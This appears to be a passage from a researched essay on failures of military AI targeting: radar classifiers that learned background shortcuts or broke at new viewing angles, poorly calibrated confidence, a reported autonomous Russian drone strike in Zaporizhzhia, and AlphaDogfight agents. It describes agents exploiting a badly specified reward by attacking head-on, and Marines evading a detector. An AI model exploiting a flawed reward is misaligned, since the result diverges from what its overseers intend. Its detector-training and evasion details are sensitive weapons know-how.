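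The 8 points may also be too high, because blanking out the surroundings removes walls and trees that could confuse even a network with no shortcut. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two networks did better on MSTAR with more of the background removed, even though the test backgrounds matched the training ones. Shaya's network did very slightly worse, so the effect seems to depend on the network.

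The starting figure of 96.8% probably also overstates the network's skill, because the test images, though not used in training, showed the same scenes as the training images. Each vehicle on sandstone appears in 384 images, covering 12 directions, 4 downward angles, 2 radio bands and 4 polarisations (orientations of the radio waves). A test image would usually have had near-duplicates in the training set, taken from the same direction with a different polarisation. Part of the 74-point loss may therefore reflect skill that the network never had.

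Even so, capability failure better explains most of the loss. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the change of scene. The best, HDANet, is trained partly to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, which should weaken a background shortcut. It reached 33.6% accuracy on full images, compared with 12.9% to 29.7% for the others, but still misidentified about two in three vehicles.

The background shortcut is easier to classify. It is a learned proxy, since nobody programmed the networks to use the ground. It explains both why they succeeded in familiar scenes and why they did worse than necessary in new ones.

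### From a wrong label to a wrong strike

The 22.8% accuracy is for classification alone, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) treats as a separate stage from detection. It therefore does not imply that a weapon using this software would hit the wrong vehicle 77% of the time. In the experiments above, people had already found each vehicle and cropped the image around it, and the network had to choose one of the known types. A weapon's radar would also pick up other objects, such as sheds and rocks. The weapon could be built to hold fire when the classifier's confidence was low, or to take another image from a different direction.

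Many labeling errors in ATRNet-STAR would also not change what a weapon attacks. Mistaking one model of bus for another counts as an error, but a weapon looking for rocket launchers should ignore both. All 40 vehicle types are civilian, so the results don't directly measure how often a network would mistake a bus for a military vehicle. Telling those two apart may be easier than distinguishing between similar vans.

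As with the Patriots in Iraq, the share of wrong strikes also depends on how many non-targets are present. Suppose one of the 40 vehicle types is the target, the software identifies 22.8% of vehicles correctly, and its errors are spread evenly across the 39 wrong labels. Each non-target then has about a 2% chance of being labelled a target. If the weapon flies over 100 targets and 100 other vehicles, the software labels about 23 of the targets and 2 of the other vehicles as targets, so 8% of the vehicles it labels as targets are mistakes. With 3,900 other vehicles, it labels about 77 of them as targets, and the share of mistakes rises to 77%.

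Real errors would be spread less evenly, and a background shortcut could concentrate them. If the network had learned to associate its target with gravel, vehicles parked in gravel yards would be most at risk.

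## Target recognition that breaks down at a new viewing angle

Radar recognition software can also fail on a familiar vehicle on familiar ground if the radar views it from a steeper angle than in the training images. Shaya measured this with the same type of network and 40 civilian vehicles used in the background experiments. This is probably the clearest measured case of capability failure in target recognition, because the amount of training data stayed fixed while the angle changed.

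The images in ATRNet-STAR come from four depression angles, measured downward from the horizontal: 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every combination that left out at least one angle, which makes 14 sets, and tested each network at the angles it had not seen. Every network received 230 images of each vehicle, split evenly among its training angles, so adding an angle never added data. The networks trained at a single angle scored as follows:

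| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

These networks identified 83% to 89% of held-out images taken at the angle each was trained on. Their average accuracy fell to 58% at 15 degrees from that angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. MSTAR's standard test, in which networks score 99%, changes the angle by only 2 degrees.

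Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. Across all 14 sets, the average score at a 15-degree gap was about 57%, and it was slightly lower with three training angles than with one. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Splitting its images between 30 and 60 degrees, on either side of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Splitting them between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because half the images came from a less useful angle. More angles might help if each added images, but Shaya did not test this. A team limited to a fixed number of images should probably collect them near the angle at which the weapon will approach.

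Simple geometry explains some of the difficulty. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees, 4.3 at 30, 2.5 at 45 and 1.4 at 60. Layover increases with the angle, so the vehicle's top appears shifted toward the radar by 0.7 metres at 15 degrees and 4.3 metres at 60. Shaya suggests that 60 degrees is the hardest angle to reach because shadows, layover and the brightest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows, which shrink by 5 metres between 15 and 30 degrees and by only 1 metre between 45 and 60.

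The radar still collected enough information, since networks trained at the steep angle could use it, but the other networks had not learned how. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, a 2026 paper on detecting faked voices, offers a way to distinguish this problem from reliance on a bad proxy. A change in conditions degrades almost any model, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model learned the wrong features, whereas a shortcut causes a selective failure. The angle results look like the first kind, because average accuracy fell in every set and no known proxy predicts the errors. However, Shaya used full images here, and the ground also looks different from a new angle, so part of the loss may come from networks that relied on the background as a shortcut.

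### Vehicles missing from the library

When a military reference library lacks images from some angle, it is more likely to lack them for a few vehicles than for all of them. Shaya simulated this with 40 vehicles. Thirty had 115 images at each of two angles, and the other ten had all 230 of their images at the first angle. Shaya tested at the second angle and rotated the groups so that each vehicle went without reference images at that angle once.

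| Training angle of the missing vehicles, and test angle | Accuracy when no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing vehicles when the other 30 have them | Share of errors on missing vehicles that name one of the 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30°, tested at 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 84% |
| 15°, tested at 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 96% |
| 15°, tested at 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 98% |

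The network trained on as many images of the missing vehicles as before, but images of other vehicles made it worse at recognizing the missing ones. At the widest gap, it assigned 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images to one of the 30 known vehicles, compared with 75% for uniform guessing. It classified nearly all the rest correctly, so it hardly ever confused one missing vehicle with another.

Shaya's explanation is that the network treats the look of a 60-degree image as evidence that the vehicle is one of the 30, a rule that always held in training. Suppose an image favours the correct vehicle over a known one by 5 to 1, but the network has learned that the known one is 50 times as likely at this angle. The wrong label then wins by 10 to 1. If the image had favoured the correct vehicle by 500 to 1, as a clearer match might, the right label would have won by 10 to 1. This would explain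 why the effect grows with the gap.

Something similar happens with ordinary pictures. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. Models trained on only some classes in a new visual style often did slightly worse on the remaining classes in that style than models trained without the style.

An error this systematic can still come mostly from incapacity. A network trained at 60 degrees identified 82.8% of vehicles at that angle. Training at 15 degrees instead lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and the incomplete library lowered it by another 13. The second drop comes from a learned proxy, but the first alone would have ruined the classifier. When the training and test angles were closest, the network could clearly recognise the missing vehicles, and the proxy lowered accuracy by only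 2.4 points. The proxy therefore did the most harm where the network had little ability left to misdirect, which makes this a poor example of goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. Briefly retraining the network on a few steep-angle images of the missing vehicles would show how much ability it had.

The rule also predicts only that the wrong label will be one of a group of 30, not which one. If a weapon's library held steep images of rocket launchers but only shallow ones of school buses, it would probably label a bus seen from above as some vehicle in the steep set. Whether the weapon attacked would depend on whether that label was "launcher". The network identified the 30 known vehicles correctly 69% to 86% of the time at the new angle, so its operators would have little reason to suspect a problem.

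### The Air Force test and the Marines

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a failure that resembles the radar results. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recognition program had learned from one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence implied 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

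The similarity between the 25% and Shaya's 26% at a 45-degree gap means little. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so Simpson's account can't show how much the angle contributed. It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer.

The perception question in the four-question test is hard to answer here. A human analyst might have found the missiles in the second sensor's data, or they might have been too blurred for anyone to find. Simpson did not describe the wrong answers, so we can't tell whether they repeated or whether a proxy explains them. If there was a proxy, the program presumably learned it. Capability failure is the better guess, since a change of sensor and angle would degrade almost any classifier. To confirm it, investigators would need the images, a list of the errors, and reruns that changed one condition at a time.

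Marines fooled a detection system in a test for *Squad X*, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for advanced technology. The programme developed sensing tools and autonomous systems to make small infantry units more aware of their surroundings. DARPA official Phil Root described the test to Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. As Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it, a squad spent six days walking around in front of the system so that it could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach and touch the robot without being noticed.

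All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that you could hear them giggling the whole time. Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The tricks need separate diagnoses. The box hid most of the human body, so the sensor may not have had the information it needed, although a box creeping across open ground might have been a clue. The somersaulting Marine was in plain view. A learned proxy, such as "an upright figure that walks", could explain both the detections in training and the misses. Missing him was still not a proxy error, because the system did not select a wrong target.

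The published account of the somersaulting Marines does not include one who walked up normally on the seventh day, so a broken sensor could have produced the same result. It also does not report whether a walking machine would have set off the system, or whether a few pictures of somersaults would have fixed the problem. With those results, DARPA could distinguish a system that looked for walkers from one that was bad at finding people. Scharre said that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023, and it is even weaker evidence of what systems can do in 2026.

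### Why confidence gives little warning

An obvious safeguard is to make the weapon hold fire when its classifier is unsure. Most classifiers give each possible label a raw score and convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The percentages depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a classifier knows two labels, "launcher" and "crane truck", and gives them scores of 12 and 8 for a sharp picture and 4 and 0 for a murky one. Its confidence in "launcher" is 98% both times, although the murky picture supplied much weaker evidence. The percentages must also add up to 100 across the known labels, so unless the developers add a label for "none of these", the classifier must give an unknown object one of the known labels.

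Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the labels given with 70% confidence are correct. Developers can check this on familiar images, but the result may not hold on other images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-processing networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 84%, and confidence differed from accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15%, and the gap grew to between 32 and 82 points, depending on the network. Nearly all the networks were overconfident.

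Holding back the least confident 10% of answers helped on clean pictures, but the benefit shrank to almost nothing as conditions worsened. Temperature scaling, the usual fix, divides all the scores by one number chosen on clean images, and it left the error under moderate cloud almost unchanged. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Lehmann and colleagues did not test changes of viewing angle, so their results support Simpson's story only indirectly.

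Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some newer networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs and became better calibrated as conditions changed. One of them, ConvNeXt, belongs to the family that Shaya used, and it stayed underconfident even under severe changes. Shaya calls the partial-library errors "confident" but reports only the labels, not the confidence scores, so that description is unproven. Hekler and colleagues also found that recalibrating the newer networks on familiar images could worsen their calibration under severe changes, and that results from web photographs transferred poorly to medical images, so they may transfer poorly to radar too.

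Developers can somewhat improve calibration in new conditions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods across eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Starting from a broadly trained network and combining several networks both helped, but improving calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. For radar, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, found temperature scaling the most reliable of the standard methods they tried on MSTAR, where the change in conditions is fairly mild.

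Better calibration may help even less against a learned proxy. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure. It rarely asked at the misplaced coin. Most of its requests came at the far wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a misplaced coin did not make it unsure. The crane-truck drone would have the same trouble, because a clearer view of a raised arm would probably make it more confident.

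A low confidence score could also prompt a weapon to look again from another direction, but the score may not drop when it should. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) describes an object detector whose average confidence stayed near 0.40 as the number of objects in the way rose from 3 to 12. With 12 objects in the way, none of its confident detections overlapped the intended target. Moving the camera would have helped a lot, but a system that moved it only when unsure would rarely have done so. Taking a second look on every approach would not depend on confidence, but it would take more time.

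The undetected Marines had no confidence score. Object detectors assign confidence scores to the objects they report, but *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that they give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas where they report nothing.

For viewing angles, Shaya proposes a check that doesn't use the network's confidence. The radar's angle is known, so software can compare it with the angles in the library and send the image to an analyst if any candidate vehicle has no images close enough to that angle. The candidates have to include vehicles the network scores as unlikely, because the wrong label usually belongs to a vehicle with images at exactly that angle. But if they include all 40 vehicles, every image at the new angle goes to the analyst until someone adds images for the ten vehicles that lack them.

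## The self-targeting drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, and killed three civilians. The drone had no radio link, so it couldn't send a doubtful picture to an analyst. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software had chosen the drone's target, probably the station's propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead.

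The newspaper relied mostly on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

### The strike

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* retells the investigation. Operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. One came down toward the station but missed it and blew up against an apartment building, close to where people had taken shelter. The blast fatally injured Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

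Reports from the day itself differ slightly. In RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), the regional governor says that a drone hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, killing two people and wounding nine. The death toll is lower because Karpiy died later. The difference in location is harder to explain. The apartment building was close to the station, so the governor may have been describing the same explosion loosely. But Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, so a different drone may have hit the grounds. If that drone came from the same group, its hit would be useful evidence of what the software could do with no building in the way.

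### The evidence that software chose the target

The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres. An operator normally flies it by radio. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the AI version carries only a camera and a computer, which it uses to navigate, search for a target and make the final attack. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russian forces had begun using them in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

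The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. But it does not show that the drone selected a target, because it could have been flying a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

The computers provide better evidence. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins, small modules that sell from $249 and can run image-recognition software. The modules were not encrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images that guided the drones and the code that listed what to attack. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* reports that the list included propane tanks.

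Accounts differ on which drones these computers came from. Gizmodo reports that one was in the debris of the drone that killed the three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other drones. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to detonate, and that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own.

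People outside the Ukrainian government can confirm what kind of computer was inside two similar drones, but the claim about the fatal drone's own computer and software depends on the word of Ukrainian officials. The claim is plausible because the drones belonged to the same campaign, but a unit testing new software may load different versions on different days.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita includes that condition, but several other outlets omit it.

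### How a small drone learns to recognise a tank

Beskrestnov told NV, in *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), that the Russian drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. A detector both finds objects and labels them, so it covers two of the five steps from sensor to strike. Developers train one roughly as follows:

1. They collect pictures, often thousands, and draw a labelled box around every object of interest.
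2. The network processes each picture in a single pass and proposes boxes of its own. Each box has a score for containing any object at all and a score for each class, such as "truck" or "propane tank".
3. The training software compares these boxes with the human ones and adjusts the network to reduce errors in position, detection and labelling.

In flight, the detector multiplies the two scores:

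confidence = score for any object × score for the class

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. The software discards boxes whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, removes duplicates, and passes one of the remaining boxes to the steering program.

A detector can learn a shortcut, as the radar networks did when they relied on the ground. If every propane tank in the training pictures stood beside a petrol station's canopy, for example, the detector could learn to rely on the canopy. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone had been trained in virtual reality, according to Rzeczpospolita. Simulated pictures are cheap to make and come with perfect labels, but they can add other shortcuts, as the simulated military tanks with missing fuel barrels did in radar recognition.

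The camera also limits what a detector can do. Suppose it has a 90-degree field of view and the network receives a picture 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres, the picture covers a strip of ground 1,000 metres across, so a vehicle 6 metres long spans about 4 pixels. At 100 metres, it spans about 19, but a drone flying at 25 metres per second is then only four seconds from the vehicle.

### Last-mile autonomy and self-selection

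Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine use last-mile autonomy, in which a person designates the target and software steers the drone through the final approach. The software does not need to recognize objects such as propane tanks. It stores the appearance of the designated patch of the image, finds that patch in the next frame, and keeps steering toward it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use last-mile autonomy routinely. Ukraine's interceptors work similarly, according to NV. An operator selects a Russian attack drone on a screen and gives the command, and the interceptor then homes in by itself.

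In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose a petrol station but apparently let the detector select an object there. The drone therefore searched much as Harpy does, but its proxy was partly learned. Its engineers specified the words "propane tank", and training determined what would count as one in an image.

Under last-mile autonomy, a person has already judged that the object is a tank or a truck, so a bad learned proxy for "tank" can't affect the initial choice. The tracking software can still switch from the chosen truck to its shadow or to another truck. Under self-selection, the drone can make both kinds of mistake.

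The two types of drone may have the same airframe, camera and computer. Hindustan Times points out that they differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision, so photographs of a wreck can't show which type it was.

### The four questions applied to the crash

It is unclear whether the drone could perceive its intended target. Its detector had reportedly trained on propane tanks, but nobody has published the drone's video or any record of what it detected during its approach. Its collision with a building suggests that it may not have seen the tanks at the end. If a camera has a clear view of a tank, a drone that flies straight along that line of sight has a clear path, unless a wing clips something, so this drone was probably off that line. It might have seen the tanks from higher up, then sunk too low and lost them behind the building. Or it might have been following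 its stored terrain images toward the station without having seen the tanks at all, in which case the software had not yet chosen a target when the drone crashed.

We can't tell from one crash whether the behaviour was orderly or whether it repeats. The Molniyas came in waves, so the results of other flights could show whether they often hit buildings, but the published accounts don't give those results. TSN's *Росія вдарила по Запоріжжю дронами* (2026) reports that a drone set another petrol station in the city on fire on 9 July. It does not identify the type of drone, and one with a human pilot could have done the same.

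The proxy "fly at propane tanks" explains why the drone approached the station, but so does the programmed route, and neither alone explains why it hit the wall. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round the building. The detector could conceivably have mistaken a pale boiler or a gas pipe on the wall for a tank, which would make the strike a proxy error. If investigators have the detector, they could test this by running it on photographs of the wall taken from the drone's approach.

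The proxy came partly from people, who chose the class, and partly from training, which supplied the visual features. Those features would matter if the drone had dived onto a water tank or a milk lorry, but nothing published suggests that it did.

The best diagnosis is a capability failure at the steering step. A fixed-wing drone can't stop or hover, and one with only a camera and a small computer may be unable to reliably judge its distance from a wall. The diagnosis would change if the drone's video showed the aim point staying on the wall throughout the dive. Ukrainian fire could also have knocked the drone off course. Irtafax reports that Ukrainian forces brought down 58 drones over the city that day, although none of the accounts mentions anyone shooting at this one.

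In the most widely reported killing by a self-targeting Russian drone, the drone was probably heading for what its users wanted it to hit but flew badly. It does not seem to have competently pursued a wrong goal, so this is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

A more capable drone might not have been safer for the people at the station. It would have hit propane tanks while civilians were nearby, and the explosion could have killed more of them. Whether the attack was lawful depends mainly on what the Russian operators knew and intended. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. If this station mainly served civilians, the operators had already chosen an unlawful target before the software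 selected what to hit. Ukrainian authorities have opened a criminal case over the day's attacks, according to Irtafax, but the publicly known facts about the drone aren't enough to determine whether this attack was lawful.

### How AI-guided drones go wrong in the field

The clearest published example of a lost lock involves the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Since the lock was on the right object at first, the tracking software most likely lost the vehicle and picked up something similar nearby, which would be a capability failure. If many Lancets had swerved toward debris, the tracker might have been following rough, high-contrast patches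 instead of vehicles, but one clip isn't enough to show a pattern.

A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years gave a broader assessment in May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on short-range drones at the front. The reported problems were all with perception and steering: the drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances.

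Drones have probably improved since then. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Hindustan Times does not report how many passed. A test range may lack the smoke, trees and wrecked vehicles that make tracking difficult at the front.

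The V2U, another Russian drone, has been selecting its own targets for longer than the AI Molniya. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U also uses a Jetson Orin and flies in groups of two to about six. Early versions had a mobile-phone modem and a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator take over. Beskrestnov later found at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*.

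Recognition is probably hardest when soldiers use ordinary cars and vans. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judges that a drone can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily, because little else looks like them. But both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles for transport near the front, and a drone would struggle to identify one as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. Better cameras would not help much with an empty van, since an army's van and a baker's van may look identical. If the developers choose "van" as a target class anyway, hitting the baker's van is a proxy error. The class is a written proxy even though the detector has learned to recognise it.

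Beskrestnov also told Mezha that drones had attacked a crowd in a market. If a V2U did this because it had learned to seek groups of people, the attack would be a much better candidate for a learned proxy than the Zaporizhzhia crash. But the operators may have sent it to attack the market, or it may have been diving at a truck behind the stalls. Determining which explanation is right would require the drone's target classes and video.

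Navigation errors can make the diagnosis even harder. A drone without satellite navigation compares the ground below with stored pictures. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* notes that this can be inaccurate at low altitude, and Calibre Defence adds that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. If a drone gets lost and then accurately hits a propane tank at the wrong petrol station, the final dive looks like a proxy error, even though a capability failure several kilometres earlier caused it.

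Rzeczpospolita reports that some people in Zaporizhzhia put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for drones to recognise. The results could show what the detector relies on. If drones ignored covered tanks but still dived at petrol stations whose tanks had been removed, the detector would most likely be responding to the canopy or the pumps. Nobody appears to have published results of this kind, or field error rates for smoke or foliage.

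### Why hit counts rarely reveal a learned proxy

Most published numbers measure success, and many come from people with an interest in showing that the technology works. Hindustan Times reports two of these numbers, one from Ukraine's defence ministry and one from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells the TFL-1 guidance module. A third comes from Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

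| Claim | Who makes it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry, in Hindustan Times | How many drones flew, and how many missed |
| TFL-1 raises hit rates two to five times | The Fourth Law, in Hindustan Times | The hit rate without the module |
| One or two drones per target are often enough, instead of eight or nine | Bondar, in Breaking Defense | How often this holds, and what the other drones hit |

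The ministry's figure could rise without any improvement in the drones. If 1,000 flights produced 100 hits in January and 10,000 flights produced 1,000 in September, hits would rise tenfold while the hit rate stayed at 10%. Bondar's figure does imply a better hit rate, because going from eight or nine drones per target to one or two would raise the rate from about 12% to between 50% and 100%. Much of that gain may come from drones' ability to keep flying after jamming cuts their link, and that ability shows little about how well they recognise targets.

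A complete count of hits and misses could still hide a learned proxy. Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones to destroy military trucks, and their detector has learned to look for large vehicles with fabric covers. They hit 700 military trucks and 30 farm lorries, and the other 270 crash in fields. The army reports a 70% success rate and 300 misses. The 700 hits are equally consistent with a detector that recognises military trucks and one that looks for fabric covers. The 30 lorries are the best evidence of the problem, but they are only a tenth of the misses, and nobody will notice the pattern unless someone records what each drone hit.

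This record is much harder to keep for a drone without a radio link, because the drone can't send back video of its last seconds. Its users may learn what it hit from a second drone or a satellite, but often they may not learn at all. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested self-selecting drones against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea and that no civilians had died, according to Rzeczpospolita. The reliability of that claim depends on how well Ukraine could see what happened on the ground. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

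### What investigators can learn from a wreck

People who find a wreck can see what the drone hit but may not know what its users wanted it to hit. The explosion usually destroys the computer, and Euromaidan Press reports that one intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit to detonate it if someone opened the top cover. Intact wrecks come from drones that failed to explode or that defenders shot down, so they are a skewed sample of all flights.

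Investigators couldn't find a learned proxy just by reading the files, even on an intact, unencrypted computer, because the features that the detector uses are spread across millions of numbers in the network. They would have to run the network on altered pictures, as Shaya did with radar images. They could photograph a petrol station, digitally remove the tanks, and check whether the detector still draws a box where the tanks were. They could also test it on pictures of tanks in a farmyard, as well as boilers, milk lorries and white vans.

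Ukrainian specialists seem to have had what they needed to run such a test, since they could read the software on the modules, but none of the accounts of the investigation describes one. The specialists had more urgent reasons to examine the drones, such as learning what the drones would attack next and how to stop them. A list of target classes may have been enough for that.

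## Air-combat agents trained by reinforcement learning

An air-combat agent trained by reinforcement learning develops its flying skill and its goal together, from the same rewards, unlike a drone that pairs an image detector with separate steering software. This makes it the closest military analogue to the CoinRun agent, which learned to dodge enemies well but ran past the coin.

The best-documented agents of this kind come from AlphaDogfight, a contest that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one gun fights. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator and practice opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest.

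### How an agent learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the training of Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up in the trials. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received exact values for its own position, motion, fuel and remaining health, and for the opponent's position, motion and health. It responded by setting the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder.

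The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of the other aircraft's nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

A beginner flying at random almost never points that precisely at another jet, so it would seldom receive any reward to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards and penalties along the way, a method called reward shaping. One penalty depended on how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent:

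penalty = (angle in degrees ÷ 180)^(4/9)

The penalty is 0.28 at 10 degrees and 0.10 at 1 degree. Without the exponent, it would be 0.06 and 0.01, so the exponent makes the agent gain much more by correcting the last few degrees. Other terms penalised flying too low or entering the opponent's cone.

The team trained three networks to fly the aircraft, using different rewards, and a fourth network chose between them ten times per second. One of the three received extra reward for getting behind the opponent, where the opponent could not shoot back. The other two did not receive this reward, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

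The agent first trained against easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning often enough, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. It eventually faced thirty different opponents as well as its own copies, all as enemies.

When the team moved its trained agent to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions per second, these differences sometimes accumulated enough to turn a win into a loss. This was a small capability failure, because the agent's goal had not changed. The team fixed it by rounding the numbers.

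### Head-on attacks in the 2020 final

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020. Its agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. DeMay and colleagues credit the agent's wins to its aggressive, very accurate gun attacks from the front, which often ended a fight as soon as the two aircraft met. The pilot survived those first passes only in the last fight.

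Human pilots train under rules that forbid such attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they normally may not attack each other head-on or come within 500 feet of each other, while the agent's tactics brought it within 100 feet of a collision. At that range, a pilot who destroys the enemy may also fly into the wreckage. A Navy pilot explains in The War Zone that training rules also usually treat 5,000 feet as ground level. The contest set that level at 1,000 feet.

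The agents attacked head-on because the scoring rewarded it. The damage formula gave full credit from any direction and included no penalty for debris or a near miss. The final used the same scoring as the training, so the attacks were not goal misgeneralization. The score was badly specified as a guide to flying real jets.

Aviation Today (2020) reports that the agent also had perfect information about both aircraft, an advantage that no pilot has in combat. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, warned that the agent might even have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact", according to Verdict. If so, some of its skill would probably have disappeared outside the simulator, which would be a capability failure.

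### From the simulator to armed aircraft

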